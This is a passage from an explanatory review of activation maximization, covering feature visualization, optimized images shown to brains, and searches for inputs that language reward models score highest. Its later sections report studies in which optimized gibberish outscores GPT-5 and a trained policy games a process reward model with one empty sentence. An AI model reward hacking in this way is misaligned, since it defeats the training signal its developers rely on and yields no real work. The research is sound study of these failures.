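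An unfamiliar subject is not enough to explain why visualizations do so badly. The team also tested two other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which contains only objects outside ImageNet's categories. In all but the last few layers of the network, NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were much more like each other than visualizations were like ImageNet photographs. But visualizations may be much further from the training data than NINCO is, so being off-distribution could still explain the result.

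Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence covers one visualization method, applied to the last layer of one fairly old network. A milder explanation is also possible, in which the picture shows the right object but its odd texture excites different units in early layers. The team accepts that this could explain differences in early layers, but the mismatch extends into middle layers that respond to parts of objects. A good picture of a cat should activate those layers in much the same way as real cats do.

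A picture could pass the check and still be wrong. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What the top of a function reveals about the rest

The same paper examines when a visualization could be guaranteed to help. Let f be a unit's activation, scaled between 0 and 1. A viewer receives the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and must then predict f for a new input.

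The trivial strategy of always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no strategy guarantees a smaller error. For any rule the viewer uses and any function f, some other network has exactly the same highest and lowest points as f, but the rule is wrong about that network by at least half the range on some input.

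An example from their proof needs only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Compare these functions:

f = x₁

g = 1 − x₂

Both f and g reach their highest value, 1, when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their lowest value, 0, when the colours are reversed. A search could therefore return the same two pictures for f and g. But when both pixels are white, f is 1 and g is 0, so the pictures show a combination that gives the highest value without showing which pixel matters.

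Even strong assumptions about f help little. The result holds if f always rises or always falls as pixels get brighter, or if it consists of linear pieces. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the unavoidable error drops to a quarter of the range. In all of these cases, the viewer cannot reliably predict even whether f's value at a new input is nearer the top or the bottom of its range. They can if they know that f changes slowly enough between inputs. They can predict the value exactly if f is constant or a straight-line function of a single variable, but no image classifier is either.

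The theorem describes the worst case, and the team leaves open how often a trained network behaves like the bad example. The theorem also applies to explanations that use real photographs, because two functions can share the same ten top-scoring photographs and still differ elsewhere. Experiments with people give a reason to prefer photographs to visualizations, but the theorem does not.

### What people can predict from the pictures

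*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much visualizations help people predict activations. Ten participants saw pairs of photographs, one that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and one that activated it very little, and chose the one they thought activated it more. To guide them, they had reference images for the channel, either visualizations made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or other photographs.

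Participants got 82 percent right with visualizations and 92 percent with photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Channels chosen for their clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than random ones. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than beginners, and photographs again helped more than visualizations.

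The 82 percent means that people's guesses are right for many of the channels in this network, which the theorem allows. But nobody knows how to tell in advance which channels people will guess wrong about.

The test was also easier than it looks. In a later version, described in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 percent, but participants still got 60 percent right for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. They could still see the weakly activating references, so they could rule out whichever photograph resembled those.

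Some of the original 82 percent probably came from the same process of elimination, but even without it, photographs helped more than visualizations. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating reference image and no weak ones, accuracy was 73 percent with a photograph and 65 percent with a visualization.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the comparison to nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Photographs helped more than visualizations for every network. One network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which should make a search less likely to end at static. Its visualizations were significantly more useful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more useful. Accuracy with photographs was around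 80 percent for all nine networks, and it fell sharply when the pairs did not come from the extremes.

Photographs alone may not reveal whether a unit responds to dog eyes or dog faces, because the two almost always appear together. *Feature Visualization* argued that visualizations have an advantage here because optimization "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". If so, people who have seen a visualization should be better at predicting how a unit's response changes when part of an image disappears.

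Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 online participants. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, placing a square patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

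| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations | 66–67% |

Visualizations helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden scored 63 percent without any reference images. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. A large square patch is a crude way to remove a feature, and a finer test might show that people had understood more. But the patches were equally crude in every condition, and visualizations had no special advantage in any comparison.

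People can also feel that they understand a feature when they do not. In their main study, Colin and colleagues explained features of six vision transformers to participants with a MACO visualization, nine photographs and heatmaps marking where the feature appeared. Participants then either described the feature in words or clicked where they expected it in a new image. They were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, but clicks for that network scored lowest, at 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for the best network.

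### Using pictures to form hypotheses

Supporters of the method have generally claimed less for it than these experiments tested. *Feature Visualization* warned that the technique "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" on its own. *Curve detectors* (2020), a study of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, for example, uses it as one of several kinds of evidence. When a search on such a neuron produces a curve, the study treats this as establishing a causal link. It then tests the neurons on artificial curves of varying radius, colour, brightness and texture, and uses ordinary photographs to check whether they also respond to something unrelated.

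Critics recommend much the same procedure. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that researchers should use their intuitions to form concrete hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other evidence such as photographs. They add that even this combination can mislead, since other researchers have changed which photographs excite a unit most without changing its visualizations. The two sides still disagree about the causal claim, where the occlusion experiment supports the critics.

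Geirhos and colleagues see two ways to make visualizations more reliable. One is to design networks with a simpler, known structure. They found preliminary support for this in 84 units of InceptionV1, where people were more accurate on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36 between change in direction and accuracy). The evidence is weak, because accuracy had no relationship with a measure of how straight the whole search path was.

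The other way is to stop maximizing the activation. *VITAL* instead adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs. These photographs come from the category being visualized or, for an inner neuron, are the patches that excite it most. A pattern repeated across the whole image would produce more high activations than the photographs do, so the method avoids it. For inner neurons, it also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the neuron, which should reduce the problem of the cow on grass.

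The VITAL images are much easier to recognize. ResNet50 assigned 99.9 percent of the VITAL images made for it to the intended category. It did so for only 29 percent of the MACO images, although MACO directly maximizes the category's score. CLIP, the zero-shot classifier that did poorly on MACO images, recognized 67 percent of the VITAL images, nearly the same share as for real photographs. When 58 people described the images in their own words, they also came closer to the right category for VITAL images than for those from the other methods.

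But VITAL begins with photographs of the category and copies their statistics, so people should be able to recognize the category in its images. Recognizing a picture is also a different task from predicting a neuron's activation, and VITAL's main experiments do not include the layer-by-layer comparison of images. VITAL also looks for a typical input instead of a peak, so it can produce a good picture of what a network normally responds to while revealing little about the inputs that an intensive search for a high score would find.

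### Showing the picture to a brain

In neuroscience, researchers can test the second conclusion directly by showing an optimized image to the animal or person whose response the network predicts. The network in these studies is an encoding model, which predicts the brain activity an image will cause. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) describes an earlier success by Bashivan and colleagues in 2019. Bashivan's team used an encoding model built on one layer of a neural network to search for images, and the resulting images drove the responses of neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain.

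Shinkle and Lescroart applied the idea to people in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. They built and searched their encoding model as follows:

1. Show people a large set of natural film clips and record each voxel's response.
2. Run every frame through Inception V3, a network already trained to classify photographs, and keep about 78,000 activations drawn from its different layers.
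3. Use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict each voxel's response from those activations.
4. Start with random noise and change the image over 2,500 steps to raise the predicted response. The prior consists of random transformations and the Fourier parameterization used in earlier work on classifiers.

The model accurately predicted responses to new film clips across the visual areas. Images made for single voxels also looked right. Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the part of the view those voxels are known to cover, and images for voxels in face-selective regions had eyes and mouths. However, the researchers judged the images only by eye and did not measure whether they excited the voxels.

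They did measure responses to images made for five whole regions, using the average of the predictions for each region's voxels. In both people tested, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and only in the face-selective region for the other.

The researchers then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. V3 (another early visual area), the body-selective region and the face-selective region each responded significantly more to the images made for that region. A scene-selective region also responded more to its own images, but the difference was not significant.

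These results give the predictions limited support. A face-selective region responded more to the image made for it than to one made for, say, a scene-selective region. The experiment did not test whether the image excited the region more than a good photograph of a face would, as a true peak should. An encoding model could have greatly overestimated the response to its optimized images and still passed this test.

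### Searching with the neuron itself

XDream is an algorithm that searches for images that excite a neuron, using the neuron's measured responses instead of an encoding model's predictions, which could be wrong. A generator draws a set of images, an electrode records how strongly a neuron in a monkey's brain fires at each one, and the algorithm uses the results to choose the next set. The generator is a broad prior that can draw rough likenesses of objects but is not limited to them.

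Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used XDream on "face neurons", so called because they fire more at faces than at other objects. The team measured this preference with an index:

(response to faces − response to other objects) / (response to faces + response to other objects)

and counted a neuron as face-selective if the index was above 0.5. A neuron that fires 30 times a second for faces and 10 times for other objects has an index of exactly 0.5.

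Overall, the images the search found excited the neurons as much as photographs of faces did, and they excited some neurons far more. One neuron's firing rate rose about 26 spikes a second above background for human faces and about 64 for the images evolved for it.

People did not see those images as faces. In one of six experiments, participants rated how face-like each image was, from 1 to 5:

| Images | Average rating |
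|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 3.1 |
| Images evolved for face neurons | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 1.2 |

When asked directly whether an image contained a face, people said yes 94 percent of the time for photographs of faces, 84 percent for faces redrawn by the generator, and 19 percent for images evolved for face neurons. The generator could produce recognizable faces, so the search could have found one, but it found something else that excited the neurons just as much.

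Among natural images, face neurons tended to fire more at those that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. Evolved images produced some of the highest firing rates, but people gave them low ratings. A neuron's firing rate would therefore have been a fair score for how face-like a natural image is, but its peak would have been badly misleading.

Bardon and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to visual features that faces tend to have, rather than to faces as a category. They point out that the neurons came from monkeys while the ratings came from people, and monkeys might see the images differently. Many neurons together might also represent the category of faces, even if no single neuron does.

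### When the peak held up

The clearest success came from XDream, which measured the real response throughout the search. It used no model to predict responses, so it had no model errors to exploit, although noise in the recordings could still have misled it. The drawback is that every candidate image takes up recording time. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to have people judge every answer that the search considers.

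Searching an encoding model takes much less effort, and it worked when the researchers used a model that had already predicted responses to new film clips, averaged over whole regions, and needed only the right region to respond more. Averaging four people's models may have helped too, because a search is less likely to exploit an error that only one of them makes. But all four models relied on the same Inception V3 features, and averaging would not remove an error caused by those features.

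The priors' contribution is less clear. Both studies used a prior, but neither compared its images with images made without one, so the priors may have contributed little to the successes. An image did not have to look natural to produce a strong response, since XDream's images looked little like faces and still excited face neurons as much as faces did. A natural appearance is also not good evidence that an image will produce a strong response. The single-voxel images showed what the researchers expected to see, but it is still unknown whether the voxels would respond to them.

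## What do language reward models score highest when their inputs are searched directly?

Among one-word answers, reward models mostly give their highest scores to sensible words such as "love", but a search that can fill 2,000 tokens finds gibberish that scores far above well-written answers.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues score every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer. This gives them a full ranking of one-token answers, from the true peak to the lowest score. Most other searches can stop short of the peak.

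Their main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten open reward models: nine from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the leading model with 2 billion parameters. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The models' vocabularies contain word fragments, computer code, emoji, blank space and control tokens as well as ordinary words, so a faulty model could have scored meaningless tokens highest.

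Eight of the ten models gave their highest score to a form of "love", usually in capitals. The other two scored "LIFE" and "freedom" highest. Words such as "joy", "happiness" and "imagination" followed. Some high-scoring entries were odd. One model's top ten included "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model ranked the end-of-text marker second and had code fragments in its top twenty. A third ranked "disputed" and "opinion" just below "LIFE" and "LOVE", though these words comment on the question more than they answer it.

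The bottom of the lists varied more between models. One model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while another gave them mainly to code fragments. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, although the question was about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the models learned to give them low scores in any context.

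The scores did depend on the question. Negative words scored higher when the question was about the worst thing ever, but a few tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both versions.

These results are reassuring about single words, but a search limited to one token can change very little. The static in the linear example got its score from many thousands of small contributions, and a one-token answer has nothing comparable.

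### Where the preferences come from

Two reward models from the same developer, one started from Gemma and the other from Llama, were trained on the same human choices, but their top answers were "love" and "freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the starting model explains the difference. They extended the search to 54 versions of the question and sorted the answers using psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value, agency (success, freedom, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship).

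The ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based reward models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The language models they were built from showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any training on human preferences.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, on the same data with the same settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. In their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially. Two models from another developer still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that developer used a method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities, which may also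 have preserved its preferences.

The 2025 study also found a preference for common words, another likely trace of the original model. More frequent words scored higher in eight of the ten models on the "greatest" question. This could be because positive words tend to be common, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word was. The effect remained in five models on the "greatest" question, two on "best" and eight on "worst". How often people use a word should not affect its reward. The preference is weak, though, since the rare words "sonder" and "felicity" still made one model's top ten.

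A reward model's highest-scoring inputs therefore partly reflect the text its base model learned from. If "freedom" scores highest, that doesn't show that the people who compared answers valued freedom most.

### Comparing the rankings with people's

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored each item as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

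The comparison uses Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in opposite order

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. The average τ between the models and the website's users was 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.29 means that a model and the users put about 64.5% of pairs in the same order. The models agreed with one another more, with an average τ of 0.55, or about 77.5% of pairs. This is still a lot of disagreement among models that score well on the same benchmark.

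People ranked "Universe" first, but its average position among the models was 320th. The top item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

Not all of this disagreement is error by the reward models. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they were asked "Which do you rank higher?" rather than which thing is greatest. Someone could rank gravity above kindness on the website and still prefer a chatbot that answers "kindness". The disagreement between models is stronger evidence of a problem, because they all scored answers to the same question. Two reward models that rank the same items very differently cannot both accurately measure the same preferences.

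### Longer answers

Christian and colleagues could not score every possible longer answer, so they searched by repeatedly swapping one token for another, using gradients to identify promising swaps. They ran this search on the Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters.

With two or three tokens, the search found "LOVE" and "LIFE" again, now with punctuation or formatting marks around them. These answers scored 9.0 and 9.4, whereas one form of "LOVE" had scored 4.6 alone. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between 4.6 and 9.0 means that people should prefer "LOVE" with these marks to "LOVE" alone by almost 90 to 1, which is hard to believe.

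For longer answers, the researchers removed "in one word" from the question. The highest-scoring results were ungrammatical strings of praise, good wishes, capital letters, formatting marks and emoji, though a reader can still get the gist. One result recommends authentic love and addresses the reader as a friend. Another began from a sentence saying that no single thing is objectively best, and the search kept that idea but added congratulations.

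These strings seem to exaggerate qualities people may like in an answer, such as warmth, enthusiasm and modesty about matters of taste. They resemble the fooling image that had a starfish's colours but no starfish. But Christian and colleagues ran only a few of these longer searches on one model, and quite different answers may score higher.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched much longer texts. Their main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. The search works roughly as follows:

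1. A language model writes an answer to a user's question.
2. A fixed substitution replaces each token with another, which turns the answer into nonsense.
3. The reward model scores the nonsense.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher after the substitution.

The substitution stays the same throughout, so the language model gradually learns which of its own tokens lead to high scores. The team used no KL penalty, so the results don't show whether one would have excluded such text. They tried two substitutions and repeated the experiment on a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The table gives average scores over 100 questions, with eight responses per question for everything except the GPT-5 answers.

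| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Gibberish, tokens read with another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish, vocabulary shuffled at random | +43.78 | +14.81 |

With the shuffled vocabulary, all 800 responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question on the Llama-based model. In the other three combinations of substitution and reward model, 93 to 98 percent of responses outscored GPT-5's. The texts mix fragments of several languages with repeated pieces of code or control tokens. When one user asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the gibberish scored 43.75 and GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

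The shuffled gibberish scores an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap would mean people prefer the gibberish by about 260 billion to 1.

None of the random text beat GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based model, so unfamiliarity alone is not enough for a high score. Most off-distribution text scores badly, and a search has to find the exceptions. Before any reinforcement learning, the shuffled gibberish averaged −18.15, even lower than random tokens, and only nine of the 800 responses beat GPT-5's. Reinforcement learning then raised the average by 62 points.

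Testing random text is a poor way to find gibberish that a reward model scores highly, because such text could be extremely rare and still exist in enormous quantities. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the number of possible texts 2,048 tokens long has more than 10,000 digits.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that answers in ordinary language can also mislead three leading reward models, each with its own weaknesses.

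### A score that jumps near the end

Zhang and colleagues also cut the gibberish for the Llama-based model with the first substitution short at various points and scored what was left. The shortest pieces had negative scores. Longer pieces had modest positive scores that varied with length, and the score at 1,792 tokens was only about +7, well below GPT-5's average. The full 2,048 tokens scored above +30.

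The first seven-eighths of the text accounted for about 7 points, and the last eighth added more than 23. The linear example does not predict this jump, because each additional value in that example contributes a similar amount, so the score should grow steadily with length.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model's response to these patterns depends on sequence length. But cutting a text short also removes its ending, and reward models usually compute the score from their internal state at the end of the text. The high score might therefore depend on what the last 256 tokens contain. Moving the ending earlier would help separate the two explanations. In either case, the search optimized only the complete response's score, since it never received a score for a shortened one.

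### Models that grade mathematical reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the complete answer. Developers use them to train language models to reason. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The models' scores run from 0 to 1.

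Researchers searched for a sequence of tokens that would raise the average score of eight flawed solutions when added to each. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, 100 added tokens raised the score from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens also worked on flawed solutions to eight problems from the following year, raising their score from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and the connecting words of mathematical writing, which contribute nothing to a proof by themselves.

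The search was much less effective on larger models. On Skywork's model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the score from 0.287 to at most 0.352. On a Qwen model of the same size, adding 100 tokens lowered the score from 0.658 to 0.437. The Qwen model is designed to identify the first mistake, so the team scored each solution by its lowest step score, and adding text does not remove a mistake that is already there.

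A different search quickly found a weakness in the Qwen model that the token search had missed. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model with the process reward model's score as the only reward. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while the share of correct answers dropped to zero. The language model had learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence has no mathematics in it, so it contains no mistakes. The token search could not find this answer because it had to keep the flawed solution.

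With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, and accuracy never exceeded 3 or 4 percent. These problems are very hard for such a small language model, so accuracy had little chance of rising, but a sound reward should then have stayed low as well. To see what the training had learned, the team reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, using problems that had not been part of the training:

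| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so 43 percent of the gain came from style. The other 57 percent remained after rewording, but it may not have come from better reasoning, since hardly any of the answers were correct.

In an earlier test of the two 7-billion-parameter models, rewording ordinary solutions made very little difference, changing most scores by less than 0.1. The Skywork models in the two tests differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a reward model can be insensitive to style on typical text while a policy trained against it gets higher scores through style.

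### Searching for readable text

None of these searches charged the optimizer for unlikely text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, did so in a search for text that excites chosen parts of Pythia-12B, an open language model. "Dreaming" is their name for activation maximization. They maximize

f(t) − λ × average of −log p(token | earlier tokens)

where t is the text, f(t) is the activation and p is the probability that a language model gives each token. The formula has the same shape as the one for images, with improbable text in place of unnatural pictures.

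The best value of λ varied a lot from one target to another, so Thompson and colleagues did not choose a single value. Their algorithm keeps several texts at once, each selected for a different λ. It swaps tokens in all of them and keeps the best text for each λ. This produces a trade-off curve that shows the highest activation found at each level of fluency.

They measure fluency by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average in the formula. A perplexity of 100 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely options. Ordinary passages of the same length (12 tokens) typically have a perplexity of about 40, and few exceed 365.

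In one experiment, the target was the model's prediction that the next word would be "dog", and the text itself could not contain that word. The lead in the table is the raw score for "dog" minus the raw score for the most likely alternative. The exponential of the lead is how many times as probable "dog" is as that alternative.

| Perplexity of the text | Lead of "dog" | Probability of "dog" relative to the best alternative |
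|---|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 | 0.2 times |
| 94 | 1.13 | 3 times |
| 208 | 3.24 | 26 times |
| 341 | 3.59 | 36 times |
| 6,718 | 4.57 | 97 times |
| 18,840 | 4.62 | 101 times |

Most of the increase in activation comes while the text is still within the normal range, and the text then becomes gibberish for a small further increase, but this pattern varies by target. A neuron in layer 17 reached an activation of 3.03 at a perplexity of 94 and only 3.62 at a perplexity of nearly 8,000. A neuron in layer 2 reached 2.59 at a perplexity of 82, but 6.71 on gibberish with a perplexity above 150,000.

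A neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." The search found that misspellings of "example" also activate it strongly, as do texts that combine several such phrases. At a fluency typical of ordinary text, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 units above those of the highest-activating passages in a sample of 500 million tokens. Across 60 random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run may end far below the peak.

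In a broader test, Thompson and colleagues chose random directions in the model's internal activations and searched for text that would push the activations along them. With no limit on perplexity, the search found text that did this better than the best passages among 100 million tokens of real text. When they considered only results within the normal range of perplexity, the real passages did slightly better, so the search's advantage in this test came from text unlike ordinary language.

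### Does fluency make the text easier to understand?

In image work, priors lower the score but help people recognize the object. Researchers still look for fluent text that activates chosen features, and *ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for this task. But in *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for text that activates features of Gemma 2 2B and found little benefit from fluency. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept.

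Stronger fluency penalties lowered the activations the search reached. Three raters scored how clearly each text showed what its feature responds to, on a scale from 1 to 5, and adding a penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Without a penalty, texts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645). Texts that activated their feature more strongly than the best example from real text were mostly easy to interpret, even though they were gibberish. In the image generator work, by contrast, activation and recognizability were not correlated.

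The raters saw an explanation and examples of each feature before judging the text, so they could recognize a pattern they might not have discovered alone.

Text may also be easier to interpret than images because a text search must use whole tokens, while an image search can spread its signal over thousands of changes too small to see. If a feature responds to the word "little", that word or something close to it will probably appear in the result. Searching over whole tokens helps less with a reward model, which gives one number for the quality of an entire answer. A good response doesn't have to contain any particular word, so a reader of high-scoring gibberish has no obvious pattern to look for.

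### How the peaks compare with those of image classifiers

In both images and long texts, searches with no prior found inputs that make no sense to people but outscore real examples. These inputs are often repetitive. Some also contain recognizable pieces of what the score is supposed to reward, such as the stitching of a baseball or the warm words in the longer answers about the best thing ever. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish contains no such pieces.

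The digit classifier described earlier labeled almost all noise images as digits, whereas both of Zhang and colleagues' reward models gave random text low scores. This is partly because a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so some category has to rank highest even when the image is noise. A reward model can give every poor answer a low score. This makes random text less likely to score high by accident, but a deliberate search still found text that scored high.

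Changes that nobody would notice can also give an image a high score, whereas changing a whole token in a text is noticeable. Static like the images Nguyen and colleagues evolved can look much the same whichever category the classifier assigns to it. A person can easily spot high-scoring gibberish, but the empty sentence about solving a problem step by step is normal English.

Image peaks made of static tend to be fragile, which is why random shifts work so well as a prior. The evidence for text is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish lost most of its score when they removed the last eighth. Tiwari and colleagues varied the tokens around their best sequence for the smaller Skywork model and measured the volume under the resulting surface of scores. That volume was 2.2 times as large as the volume around random tokens. Some of the difference reflects the peak's greater height, but the scores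 stayed high over a wide area, so small random changes would probably not move a search off the peak.

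## Is a KL penalty the same kind of thing as an image prior?

A KL penalty might have kept out the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. When training under this penalty fully succeeds, each response's log-probability is the sum of a log-prior and a score, the same kind of sum used in an image search that includes the probability of the image. But a high enough score can still outweigh the prior, and a reference policy differs from an image prior in several ways.

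### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

sum of π(y) × r(y) − β × sum of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy can make one response more likely only by making others less likely. Adding a tiny amount of probability to response y changes the total at a rate of

r(y) − β × [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1]

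At the optimum this rate is the same for every response. Otherwise, moving probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would still improve the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and rearranging, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

or, without the logarithms,

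π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with a plain and a gushing answer, the even split was the best of three policies at β = 1. The formula gives the exact optimum, which is 55 percent plain and 45 percent gushing.

Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because Z and each term are multiplied by the same factor. A reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore has no effect here, but its scale does, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

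Computing Z would require summing over every possible text, so developers have to train towards the best policy instead of calculating it from the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula to train a policy directly from human comparisons, without a separate reward model. This works because Z cancels out when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

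### The same sum as in image search

Bayes' rule, which Plug & Play Generative Networks used for images, has the same form once we take logarithms:

log p(x | class) = log p(x) + log p(class | x) + constant

The reference policy takes the place of p(x), and the reward divided by β takes the place of the classifier's log-probability. If an image search instead maximizes a raw score a(x) plus λ × log p(x), dividing by λ gives a(x)/λ + log p(x), so β corresponds to λ. Nguyen and colleagues point out that searching without a prior treats all images as equally probable. The counterpart in text would be a reference policy that picks every token uniformly at random, which would not favour language over gibberish.

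Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, which adjusts a network until its distribution is as close as possible to a posterior that is too costly to compute. An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes this exact:

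β log Z − value of the objective = β × KL(π ‖ best policy)

The left side is how far a policy falls short of the highest possible value. In the plain-and-gushing example, that value is 1.494 and the even split achieves 1.489. The difference of 0.005 is the even split's divergence from the 55–45 policy.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, training at β = 1 multiplies A's probability relative to B's by exactly the predicted odds that a person prefers A. At β = 0.1, it multiplies by those odds to the tenth power, as if ten people had independently made the same choice. The predicted odds are absurd for gibberish, so Bayesian inference that treats them as evidence gives a bad posterior.

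Korbak and colleagues say training can fail because the target distribution is wrong or because the policy approximates it poorly. High-scoring gibberish is a fault in the target, so more thorough training would make the policy worse. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian reading doesn't explain some observations, such as why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but real training often stops earlier. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance.

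### A rare answer with a very high reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, an ordinary one, a good one and gibberish, which the reward model scores 1, 3 and 40. The reference policy gives the gibberish one time in a billion. The last three columns show how often the best policy would give each answer.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | β = 4 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
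| Ordinary | about 0.9 | 1 | 84.5% | 61.4% | about 0.000001% |
| Good | about 0.1 | 3 | 15.5% | 18.5% | about 0.000001% |
| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | 40 | 0.002% | 20.1% | over 99.999% |

At β = 2, the gibberish gets a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million, which nearly cancels its one-in-a-billion probability. The gibberish's share rises from 0.5 percent at β = 2.5 to 99.4 percent at β = 1.5, so a developer who lowers β gradually would get little warning.

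The gibberish remains less likely than the ordinary answer as long as

log(π_ref(ordinary) / π_ref(gibberish)) > (r(gibberish) − r(ordinary)) / β

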